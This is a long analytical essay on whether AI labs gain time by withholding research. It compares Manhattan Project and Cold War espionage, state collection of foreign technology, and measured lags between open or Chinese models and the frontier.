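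Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and a communist, came to America with the British mission. American officials accepted Britain's assurance that he could be trusted and made no further inquiry, according to the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). In 1944 he worked at Columbia on enriching uranium by diffusing it as a gas, and from that August until June 1946 he was at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. He gave the Soviets extensive written data about his work at both places. He also gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. They learned from him that plutonium atoms split spontaneously at a troublesome rate, which they could not have measured because they had no plutonium.

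Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, decided at 19 to give secrets to the Soviet Union. In a reply to a reader of his blog on nuclear secrecy, Wellerstein (2015, *Why spy?*) wrote that Hall, Fuchs and the machinist David Greenglass together gave Moscow a reasonably complete understanding of implosion, the technique of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives. None of the three spied mainly because a recruiter had tricked or forced him. Wellerstein compares the Los Alamos spies to moles, who did more or less their normal jobs while working for two sides.

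The project's security officers read mail and listened to telephone calls, and the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) records more than 1,500 leak investigations, but the officers caught none of the Los Alamos spies. A declassified memo by the American code-breaking agency AFSA (1950) dates the identification of Fuchs to August 1949, the month the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The authorities never charged Hall. Los Alamos would have looked secure in 1948 to anyone judging it by known thefts, so AI labs' clean record deserves similar caution.

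### How Soviet scientists used the secrets

The stolen MAUD report lay unused for about a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that his British agents' material was too good to be true. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist chosen to lead the Soviet project, first saw the report in late 1942. He concluded that excellent physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought.

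Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. He suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and they then did the work independently, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's book. Many thought he had remarkable intuition, and some believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Soviet scientists repeated the research because they did not entirely trust the intelligence. A published result would have reached all of them at once, whereas a suspicious police chief decided who could read the intelligence.

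Although it had the secrets, the Soviet project stayed small until the Americans bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. It may have employed about 1,000 people early that year, but by 1951 it employed over 600,000, most of them looking for uranium, mining it or building plants. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. That year its search teams found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The find may have saved about as much time as the spying did.

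Kurchatov and Khariton copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, but problems producing plutonium, including a year-long shutdown of the first production reactor, helped delay the test until August 1949.

American and Soviet estimates of the time the spies saved agree fairly well. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the 1950 newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee's staff thought that Fuchs, Greenglass and two other scientists had together saved at least 18 months, though they had no proof that one of the four, Bruno Pontecorvo, spied before he fled to the Soviet Union. Flerov, who had reason to stress Soviet achievement, said spies had saved one or two years at most, according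 to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

Wellerstein thinks it is very hard to quantify how much time spying saved the Soviet Union, since Soviet scientists redid the work themselves, and the estimates are all informed guesses. They conflict with the claim, in a CIA book review, that the 1949 test was the "direct result" of infiltrating the Manhattan Project. If spying saved one or two years, perfect secrecy would have delayed the first Soviet test only to about 1950 or 1951. In 1946, American intelligence, which did not know about the spies at Los Alamos, predicted that the test would come between 1950 and 1953.

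A later theft may have helped even less. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets an early American concept for a hydrogen bomb. Moscow set up two groups and showed the intelligence to only one. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, came up with the first design the Soviet Union tested, in 1953. The Americans later abandoned the concept Fuchs had passed on. Spies who steal unfinished research get its mistakes too, and an AI lab's internal documents probably contain many ideas that its researchers will soon drop.

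### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a technical history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. President Truman had approved its release, according to Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data (2017). Smyth described the laboratories, the physics and the successful methods of producing bomb material, but left out the engineering details.

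Scientists wanted citizens to understand the weapon, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted an official limit on what others could reveal. Smyth later recalled that the officials responsible for secrecy thought it could not last, because so many people had taken part and the discoveries were so spectacular. Groves expected newspapers to piece together the general methods, so he tried to protect only the details. Critics at the time objected that he should have protected the general methods instead, because anyone guided by them would discover the details along the way.

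Soviet translators quickly produced a careful Russian edition, working mainly from the version that Princeton University Press issued in September. The Americans had removed from that version a sentence revealing that an unforeseen by-product had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors, but the Russian edition included it. According to the blog Restricted Data, the American physicist Arnold Kramish concluded in 1948 that someone had compared the two versions closely. A reader of the blog later found that the British edition and a 1947 American reprint had also kept the sentence, so the censors had not removed it consistently. Trying to withdraw the sentence may well have drawn attention to the reactor problem.

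The published Smyth Report reached more people than the stolen documents did. Kurchatov kept stolen documents in his desk drawer, while Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, a prisoner with no training in nuclear physics, read the report in a labour camp and lectured on it to his cellmates. None of the historians' estimates cited here separates the time the report saved the Soviet Union from the time Soviet spies saved it, so the report may account for some of the savings attributed to the spies.

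### What Germany did not learn

Secrecy seems to have worked better against Germany. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), on the US Department of Energy's OSTI history site, counts keeping the bomb secret from Germany and Japan as a success. The MAUD report went to Washington openly and to Moscow through a spy, but never reached Berlin.

Fermi's unpublished figure for carbon is the most specific evidence that withholding publication hurt the German effort. German physicists measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons. They never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Germans would at least have learned that their measurement was wrong.

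The mistake matters less in other accounts. In one, the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle showed that impurities in the carbon could explain the poor result, but army officials still chose heavy water because they thought purifying carbon would cost too much. If so, Fermi's figure would have confirmed what they already suspected, though it might have persuaded them to pay for purer carbon.

A working reactor would not have been a bomb either. Germany never committed itself to building a bomb, and about 1,000 people worked on its whole project. Werner Heisenberg, its best-known physicist, was still unsure how much material a bomb needed when he heard about Hiroshima. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, he named a sum so small that Speer decided the scientists were not serious. Historians disagree about whether Heisenberg hid what he knew,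 made errors or lacked the will. Any of these could explain the German failure without American secrecy, so the comparison shows only that silence may have worked against a state without spies.

### What compartments kept from the spies

Groves's project pioneered or refined many of the compartmentalization practices that RAND now recommends to AI labs. These practices limited what each spy could pass on. Fuchs knew a great deal about enriching uranium and designing bombs but much less about the reactors that made plutonium. The Joint Committee's staff thought this left a broad gap that the Soviets had to fill through their own research or another informant. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, had learned some of the missing information on visits to a Chicago laboratory, which shows that a second spy can supply some of what compartmentalization keeps from the first.

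The barriers were weaker inside Los Alamos. The committee's staff believed that no information there was withheld from Fuchs. Greenglass, who made moulds for the explosives, learned far more than his job required. In 1950 Dean estimated that only about 150 people in America would know how to make the bomb, as Fuchs had. That is a small number of readers by the standard of the earlier model of readers and copies, but one determined reader was enough to leak the secret.

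### How far the case applies to AI

Critics of withholding publication can point out that the Soviet Union got the most closely guarded secrets of the war while American academics did not. Defenders can reply that the Soviets got those secrets through a few agents, distrusted the information for a year and then had to check it. Wellerstein attributes a similar argument to Groves and other well-informed generals, who expected secrecy to delay a rival's bomb and make it more expensive, not to prevent it. The bomb project supports both arguments, but it differs from AI development in several ways that make it a poor guide to how much time an AI lab could gain.

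The Soviet Union had to find uranium and build an industry before it could test a stolen design. A Chinese AI company that already has chips and engineers could try a stolen training method within weeks, so it could benefit much sooner from either theft or a published paper. American controls on chip exports create some scarcity, but Chinese labs are still better equipped to use what they learn than Soviet physicists were in August 1945.

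The bomb project also had to keep its secrets from Germany for only about five years, until Germany surrendered. AI companies expect no such end to their competition, though many of their methods stay useful for much less time than a bomb design.

The American government ran a single atomic bomb project and could decide what everyone in it published. In AI, several companies work on the same problems, and the products they sell reveal some of their methods, whereas the bomb's designers gave Germany nothing to examine.

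Fuchs mostly passed on large engineering designs, with measurements and calculations he had to write down. The carbon figure is more like an algorithmic insight, because it was a single number that could redirect a whole research programme. Fermi's group could have revealed it in one conversation, but there is no sign that any of them told the Germans. The group was small and included several refugees from fascism, so it was very different from the workforce of thousands at a large AI company today.

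## Studies of how states collect foreign technology

The Soviet bomb project is one case of a state using stolen secrets. Government panels, economists and researchers on intelligence have studied more broadly how states collect foreign technology. Their work can help show how much a state learns from open publications compared with spying, and how much it gains from what its spies steal.

### What the Soviet Union got from open science

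By 1982 some American officials wanted tighter controls on scientific communication because they thought the Soviet military was benefiting from American research. A panel led by the physicist Dale Corson examined the evidence and concluded, in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), that open scientific communication accounted for "a very small part" of the militarily useful technology that had reached the Soviet Union.

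The panel relied on secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies, and six members with the highest clearances received further briefings. No agency could give them specific evidence that information from American academics had damaged national security. Nearly all the incidents they heard about involved Soviet-bloc visitors who abused their status, for example by studying outside their agreed field or spending too long in the library. In a memorandum the National Academies published with the report, the six members wrote that most American researchers would look suspicious by such standards.

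Admiral Bobby Inman, a senior intelligence official, told the Senate that Soviet and East European intelligence services collected about 70% of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union acquired. That figure includes technology the services collected openly as well as secretly, so it isn't the share that spies stole. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and from publications that other Soviet bodies gathered.

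In 1981 a KGB officer codenamed Farewell began giving the West internal records of the Soviet collection programme. A National Academies panel used them in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987). According to the records, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests for foreign documents and equipment between 1976 and 1980, about half of all requests. Intelligence services were responsible for 60 to 70% of the requests met. Inman's figure is similar, but he spoke after the West had the Farewell papers, so his figure may come from the same records. The panel warned that Soviet officials may have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors.

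Corson's panel admitted that the evidence on publications was weak. To measure how much any one channel contributed, analysts would have had to trace many pieces of information from American laboratories into particular Soviet weapons. They had not done this, and the agencies had concentrated on finding spies and smugglers. Reading a journal also leaves no trace for a counterintelligence officer to find. The panel accepted that open research had added to the Soviet Union's general scientific knowledge, and its finding that nobody had traced serious military harm to publications does not show that there was none.

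The six cleared members also said that Soviet collectors first took what they could from open sources, then sought the rest through illegal purchases or spying. Soviet planners tended to choose the easiest targets. If Chinese collectors work in the same way, withholding a paper makes a lab's method a harder target.

Corson's panel thought that a country generally protects itself better by advancing quickly than by hiding what it knows. It advised the government to restrict university research only if the work passed four tests:

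- The technology is developing rapidly, with a short path from science to application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit soon.
- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

AI methods easily pass the speed test, but many would fail the last test because Chinese companies now develop their own methods. Although the panel was writing about government limits on universities, a company could ask the same questions before withholding a paper.

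### How long secrets last

Twelve years earlier, the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, had published the findings of a task force on secrecy. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the task force, and its members included Edward Teller, who had voted with Szilard in 1939 to delay the Columbia papers.

The task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret from potential enemies for perhaps five years on average, and advised officials not to count on more than one year for vital information. In its summary it was more pessimistic, calling it unlikely that classified information would stay secure for as long as five years. Both estimates are guesses by experienced scientists and engineers, who did not measure how long actual secrets had lasted. They gave the example of the hydrogen bomb, which Britain and China soon built although the United States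 and the Soviet Union had gone to great lengths to protect their designs.

The task force's pessimism about secrecy is less discouraging for a frontier AI lab than it was for the Pentagon, because a year of secrecy would matter more in AI than it does for a weapon that will stay in service for decades. At the estimated rate of improvement in methods, a rival using last year's methods would need nearly three times as much computation as the lab to get the same result.

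The task force also made the critics' central argument, half a century before AI companies debated it. It believed that secrecy may sometimes keep information from friends more effectively than from enemies. It reasoned that a determined and unscrupulous adversary can usually get past an open society's barriers given time. The barriers hold better against "restrained friends" and incompetents, but the task force thought neither group posed a serious threat. Aschenbrenner would disagree about the incompetents, since he worries about what a rogue state could do with powerful AI.

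Seitz and his colleagues wanted to leave research mostly open but protect detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, which matter most when a weapon approaches production. They thought the Pentagon could cut classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90%, which would let officials guard the rest more carefully.

This advice is harder to apply to AI because research is so close to production. An aircraft designer may need years to turn a finding in aerodynamics into a blueprint, but a few lines of training code can be both a finding and its working implementation. The nearest equivalent is to publish general ideas and protect the full recipe, including the settings, the data mixture and the engineering that makes a large training run work.

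The task force thought openness had helped America stay ahead. It credited the release of wartime research in 1946 with greatly increasing the American lead in microwave electronics and computing, and it doubted that transistors would have developed as well under secrecy. These examples are plausible, but the members could not observe how these fields would have developed in secret.

### China's open-source system

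William Hannas and Huey-meei Chang have studied how China follows foreign science for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They describe a system of some 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives, based on statutes dating back to 1958. The profession has more than a dozen journals, and China's leaders rely on its work when making national decisions. China turns to open sources first, while the United States uses them mainly to support secret reporting. Hannas and Chang say the system helped China develop nuclear weapons.

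They worked from Chinese documents, which are good evidence of how officials designed the system but weaker evidence of how much it has achieved. The number of staff doesn't measure results either. The Soviet Union may also have employed about 100,000 people to sift and distribute unclassified foreign material, and the six members of Corson's panel who held security clearances doubted that this was an effective way to transfer technology. Hannas, quoted in CSET's *The US Could Learn Something From China's Spy Tactics*, called the gathering of open material "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's effort.

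The usual figure for how much China gets from open sources comes from a textbook, Huo and Wang (1991), *Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense S&T Intelligence*. Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, who taught at a defence information centre in Beijing, drew on more than thirty years of collection work. According to the Taipei Times (1999), the book claims that open sources can supply about 80% of the intelligence the Chinese military needs.

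*Chinese espionage handbook details ease of swiping secrets* (Gertz, 2000) quotes a translated passage in which Huo and Wang wrote only that "in foreign countries it is believed" that public materials can yield 80% or more of intelligence. They mentioned probability analysis but gave no count of their own. They put the share of Chinese intelligence that needs special means at 20% or less, and those means included satellites and electronic eavesdropping as well as agents who buy or steal. American estimates of how much open sources contribute to the intelligence used in government vary even more, from 35% to 95% in surveys mentioned in an article published by the CIA.

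| Who gave the figure | Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence official, 1982 | About 70% through Soviet-bloc intelligence services | Militarily significant technology, by who collected it | Statement to the Senate |
| Soviet planners, 1976–80 | 60–70% through the same services | Requests fully met | Internal records leaked to the West |
| Chinese textbook, 1991 | 80% or more from public material | Intelligence in general | A belief attributed to foreign countries |
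| US surveys | 35–95% from open sources | Intelligence used in the US government | Several surveys that disagree |

These figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. A state could get most of its information from journals and still get its most valuable technology from spies. The 1987 panel reported that senior Western intelligence officials held roughly this view. They ranked espionage as the most valuable Soviet channel, followed by smuggled goods and then technology that was under no controls.

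Huo and Wang also warned against judging collection by volume. In their first chapter, they list gauging the work solely by the amount of information collected among the outdated ideas that collectors should abandon, though Gertz quoted the passage as if it described their method. A lab can therefore learn little from their 80% figure about what it would lose by publishing, since a single withheld method could be worth more than thousands of published papers.

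In a chapter on sources, Huo and Wang wrote that published documents are cheap, plentiful and easy to search, but that partial results generally take two to three years to reach print. Conversation is faster, lets the listener ask questions, and often includes details that papers leave out. Huo and Wang expected it to become more important as a source.

Huo and Wang's example of an accidental leak was a secret report on nuclear weapons that the Los Alamos laboratory had declassified by mistake. They concluded that such finds depend partly on luck, so collectors should watch promising sources constantly. Today that would include AI companies' software updates, such as the one that exposed the code of Claude Code. Collectors also learn when other collectors are exposed. Huo and Wang's reference list includes the report number of *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*,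 a public warning about Soviet collection from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense.

Chinese intelligence still seems interested in AI research done outside the big companies. Mint reports that in September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that a Chinese institute was funding British academic research on AI and passing it to China's main spy agency. MI5 said more than 100 academics might have helped unwittingly. A sponsor gets early access to research and some influence over what academics study, neither of which it would get from reading the eventual papers. The case suggests that open and secret collection can be hard to separate.

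### What East Germany gained from its spies

The best measurement of what stolen knowledge is worth comes from East Germany. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Stasi's foreign intelligence service used a database called SIRA to record what its informants sent from the West. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports that SIRA lists 189,725 pieces of information, with the dates they were received and the code names of their sources.

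Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, related the flow of this information to the gap in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) between East and West Germany in each industry. They found that espionage significantly narrowed the gaps, and estimate that without it the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

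Even with this gain, East Germany remained far behind. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, says West Germany was 3.6 times as productive by then. Combined with the 13.3% estimate, this suggests the ratio would have been a little over four without spying. ITIF also reports results from an earlier version of the study, which estimated a 10.3% loss without espionage and found that espionage raised productivity in the electronics industry by 41%. The change from 10.3% to 13.3% gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on choices in the analysis.

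Cause is hard to establish in such data. East Germany's planners might have sent more spies after the industries in which they were also investing most, and productivity would then have risen for both reasons. The American Economic Association illustrated the study with a chart of East German computer production beside the inflow of intelligence reports, but the chart can't separate the effect of spying from that of investment. The reliability of the 13.3% figure depends on how well Glitz and Meyersson separated them.

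East German engineers could also read Western journals, so the estimated gain presumably came on top of what they learned from publications. This suggests that West German companies had valuable unpublished knowledge, and that keeping it unpublished did not stop a determined intelligence service from getting much of it.

Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. If ten of a lab's 1,000 internal documents contain the methods that matter, a thief who copies 100 at random has about a 65% chance of getting at least one of the ten, but on average gets only one. An insider who knew which ten mattered could get them all by copying only those. Publishing a paper shows every reader which finding is important, so withholding it helps most against thieves who don't know what to look for.

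Glitz and Meyersson also found larger returns to espionage in industries closer to the West German technological frontier. China is the rival closest to the American AI labs, so if AI follows the same pattern, China would gain more from each stolen method than a weaker state would. A weak state might gain little even from a published method.

Espionage may also hold back the state that relies on it. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that espionage competes with a country's own research and that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. The 1987 panel judged that the Soviet Union was on average five to ten years behind the West in most technologies with both civilian and military uses and was not catching up. The panel thought that dependence on Western equipment, much of it outdated, might have widened the gap, particularly in computer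 science.

### Why stolen designs often fail

The Soviet Union's difficulties show how much a state's ability to use stolen technology matters. Soviet engineers could take apart a Western computer chip, but the National Academies panel considered this generally unproductive, because making such a chip depends more on the factory than on the features an engineer can see. Even with access to every detail of the process, American companies needed great care and considerable time to reproduce their own products in foreign subsidiaries.

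Part of the reason is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Corson's panel distinguished it from theory, equipment and news of scientific progress, and observed that scientific papers generally don't contain it. People learn it by working alongside others, as apprentices do. American intelligence agencies were therefore especially concerned about long visits in which a Soviet scientist took part in the research.

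The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made a similar argument about China in 2019. They compared Germany's rapid imitation of British battleships before the First World War with China's difficulty in matching the American F-22 fighter. They argued that weapons have become so complex that a state needs much of the same industrial and scientific base as the original developer to copy one, even if its hackers have stolen the designs.

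Soviet secrecy also isolated laboratories from one another and from the design bureaus that needed their results. Scientists therefore duplicated work, new ideas spread slowly, and errors survived because too few colleagues checked them. So compartmentalization may hinder a state that steals technology as well as the state it steals from.

Nobody knows how much the stolen material was worth to the Soviet military. The Soviets calculated that two ministries saved about $800 million in research between 1976 and 1980. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites estimates presented to Congress of far more than $100 billion. The figures probably cover different periods and programmes, but they differ by more than a hundredfold, which makes both hard to trust. The 1987 panel found the Defense Department's own estimate unpersuasive.

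As in East Germany, Western material mostly helped Soviet engineers who were already working on the problem. The Los Angeles Times (1985), citing an American government study, reported that acquisitions started new projects in only 5% of cases and raised technical levels in 66%.

### Whether these limits apply to AI

Many of these obstacles are smaller for AI methods, which a thief can try without building a new factory. A small-scale test may show within days whether a method works. The 1987 panel was generally pessimistic about copying, but it noted that a few precision machines, such as grinders for ball bearings, could give the Soviets great leverage because each one helped produce many other things. A training method that improves every later model has a similar effect.

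China also has people who can use the technology it collects. Amodei has credited DeepSeek with engineering innovations like those of the leading American labs. More recently, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cipher Brief quoted him in an opinion article by people who sell secure communication systems and so had an interest in making the threat sound serious. Sacks may have overrated the model, but Soviet computers in 1987 were clearly worse than American ones.

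A lab's large training runs depend on judgement about when a run is going wrong, which failures to ignore and which small-scale results will hold up at full scale. Employees learn much of this on the job. A stolen file may contain the final settings without the reasons for them, and those settings may suit only the lab's own chips and data. These difficulties would probably only delay a competent Chinese lab, but a state with few AI engineers might get almost nothing from the same file.

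This weakens the defenders' argument about keeping methods from weak states. Withholding matters more for countries in between, which have capable engineers and some chips but a modest intelligence service. Both sides of the public debate focus on China and pay little attention to these countries.

### Reading a paper and sorting stolen files

Researchers who publish a paper choose one result from many attempts, explain why it works, describe the experiments that support it and compare it with earlier methods. Reviewers and other laboratories may then find mistakes. A spy with a copy of a lab's code and chat messages has to do most of this work without help, starting with finding out which ideas the lab still uses.

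Huo and Wang made the same point about open material. They distinguished information, everything a collector gathers, from intelligence, the particular knowledge someone needs to solve a problem. A reader has to find the relevant piece in a "vast sea of data" and understand it, and how well they do this depends on their background. Huo and Wang recalled that during the Cultural Revolution China left collected research in warehouses, where mice ate it, so collecting it did nothing for Chinese weapons designers.

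Stolen files are harder to use than published papers because people write them for colleagues who already know the context. The state's own secrecy adds to the difficulty, as it did for Kurchatov's colleagues in the Soviet bomb project. Withholding publication can therefore slow a state even after its spies have stolen the files.

The advantage is much smaller if the spy has recruited someone who understands the work. That person can pick out the useful documents, explain them and answer questions. An engineer who moves to a Chinese company can do all this openly and also bring know-how that was never written down. Ding had this kind of plan, since he intended to build the system himself.

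AI tools could also make stolen files easier to use. A coding assistant can search a large body of code, explain an unfamiliar program and help adapt it to different hardware, work that once required many engineers. The Soviet and East German evidence predates these tools, and no published study appears to measure how much time they save a thief.

Suppose that stolen methods take four months longer to put to use than published ones. By a rough calculation from the estimated rate of improvement in methods, a thief who is always four months behind needs about 41% more computation than the lab to match it. If AI tools cut the delay to one month, the figure falls to about 9%. The tools can't remove the delay entirely, because the thief still has to test the methods, and the files may not show which ones the lab has since abandoned.

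## How quickly unpublished methods appear elsewhere

A rival may get an unpublished method without stealing anything, by discovering it independently, hiring someone who knows it or working it out from the product. No one seems to have measured how quickly individual methods spread through the industry, but several groups have measured how long publicly downloadable models take to match the best closed ones.

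### How long closed models stay ahead

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models (those whose weights are free to download) lagged the frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It repeated the measurement for January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months.

Epoch combines scores on many benchmarks into one index. For each day, its researchers take the best open model then available and find the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This test is generous to open models, because an open model counts as level with the world's best if it scores higher in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the 2026 lag rose from four months to six.

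For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But each score could easily be off by several points, so the two may count as level under the generous test.

The true lag may also be longer than Epoch's figure. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. Closed labs don't always release their best models, so a lab may have had a method for months before the public release from which the lag is measured.

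The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open models of 2026 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level. It also tested models in simulated company networks, where they had to chain many steps into a complete attack. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks, but only a nearly seven-month-old one on the networks. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few networks, and warns against applying its results to skills other than hacking.

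The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI, uses a method from school testing to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty together, as if models were students and tasks were exam questions. Using tests in five fields, including some that are not public, CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

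Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind American models depend on the test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. DeepSeek's own paper estimated a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, the model came out five months behind.

More recent figures are towards the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a furniture-assembly test of visual reasoning in September 2026, and six to seven months on hacking skills in October.

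| Measured by | What they compared | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | The same | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
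| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

For someone worried mainly about China, how far Chinese models lag may matter more than how far open-weight models do. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The average gap is longer than the open-weight lag partly because some leading open models, such as Meta's Llama, were American.

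Some capabilities take longer to spread. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that UK AISI had seen since it began testing, and the institute would not predict whether open models would repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The two institutes did not estimate how many months this gap represents.

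### Whether the lag grew as labs published less

There is no good baseline for judging whether the lag has grown since labs began withholding publication, as one might expect if withholding slows rivals. Epoch's series starts in January 2023, about when Google began holding back papers and shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing how it had built it.

The figures since then show no consistent trend. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. A capable open rival to OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared after four months but did not fully catch up. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, but its two tests for catching up differ by more than that. UK AISI's estimate of the lag on hacking fell.

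A clear trend would not isolate the effect of secrecy either, because computing power also has a large effect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. It tentatively attributes the steady gap in capabilities to a roughly steady gap in computing power. If American export controls and new data centres widen the gap in computing power, the lag could grow even if labs published everything.

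Other changes could hide a real effect of secrecy. If withholding papers added two months to the lag while training on the answers of American models removed two months, the measured lag would not change, and a critic could wrongly conclude that secrecy had no effect. Hiring can shorten or lengthen the lag, depending on who moves where. Chinese companies have also published many of their own methods. This helps other open developers catch up, but it also helps the closed labs, which can use the ideas on far more chips.

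The lag also measures capability rather than knowledge of methods. A rival with a weaker method can match a lab's model by using more chips, and a rival that knows the lab's secret may lack the chips to use it. A better test would follow individual methods, some published and some withheld, and record when competitors began using each. The results would still be hard to interpret, because labs presumably withhold the methods they consider most valuable, and competitors have the strongest reasons to look for those.

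### Reasoning models, from September 2024 to January 2025

Reasoning models come closest to such a test, because both dates are known. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. It did not describe the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

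DeepSeek released a public preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper describing the training. DeepSeek had given the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similar method the same week, and academics soon reproduced the basic effect in small models.

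DeepSeek already had much of what it needed. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, it had published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used for R1. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation as o1, though it calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess.

What DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models is disputed. In late January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected for training contained many such answers. Both statements could be true, at least of the model that DeepSeek built R1 on. Training on these answers could have improved that model, but OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, so it would have been hard to copy o1's way of reasoning from its answers alone.

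A model trained on another model's answers may overuse the same words and phrases, so some analysts look for these similarities. On this evidence, DeepSeek seems to have switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini as a source of training text. Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this, having also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's output. Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek got o1's training method through a break-in or a spy.

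OpenAI gained less than the four months between o1 and R1 by not publishing a paper in September, because DeepSeek would have needed time to implement a published recipe and train a model with it. Epoch uses three months as an illustrative length for a new training run, and DeepSeek had a preview ready in ten weeks without a published recipe. A paper might therefore have saved DeepSeek only a few weeks.

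OpenAI's secrecy before the launch probably mattered more. Competitors had less reason to spend heavily on this kind of training before they knew it worked at scale. The launch showed them that it did, and they could then look for the details with some confidence of success. Epoch thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its lead over DeepSeek longer than the public dates suggest.

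### Three ways to learn a method without a break-in

Of the ways an unpublished method can appear elsewhere, independent discovery is the hardest for a lab to prevent. Researchers in different companies read the same older papers, use similar hardware and run into the same problems, so they often try similar solutions. DeepSeek, for example, had one ingredient, GRPO, before it saw OpenAI's product. Epoch doubts that companies with less computing power will generally discover methods faster, because testing an idea at scale takes a lot of computation. It notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips, developed many of the most important innovations.

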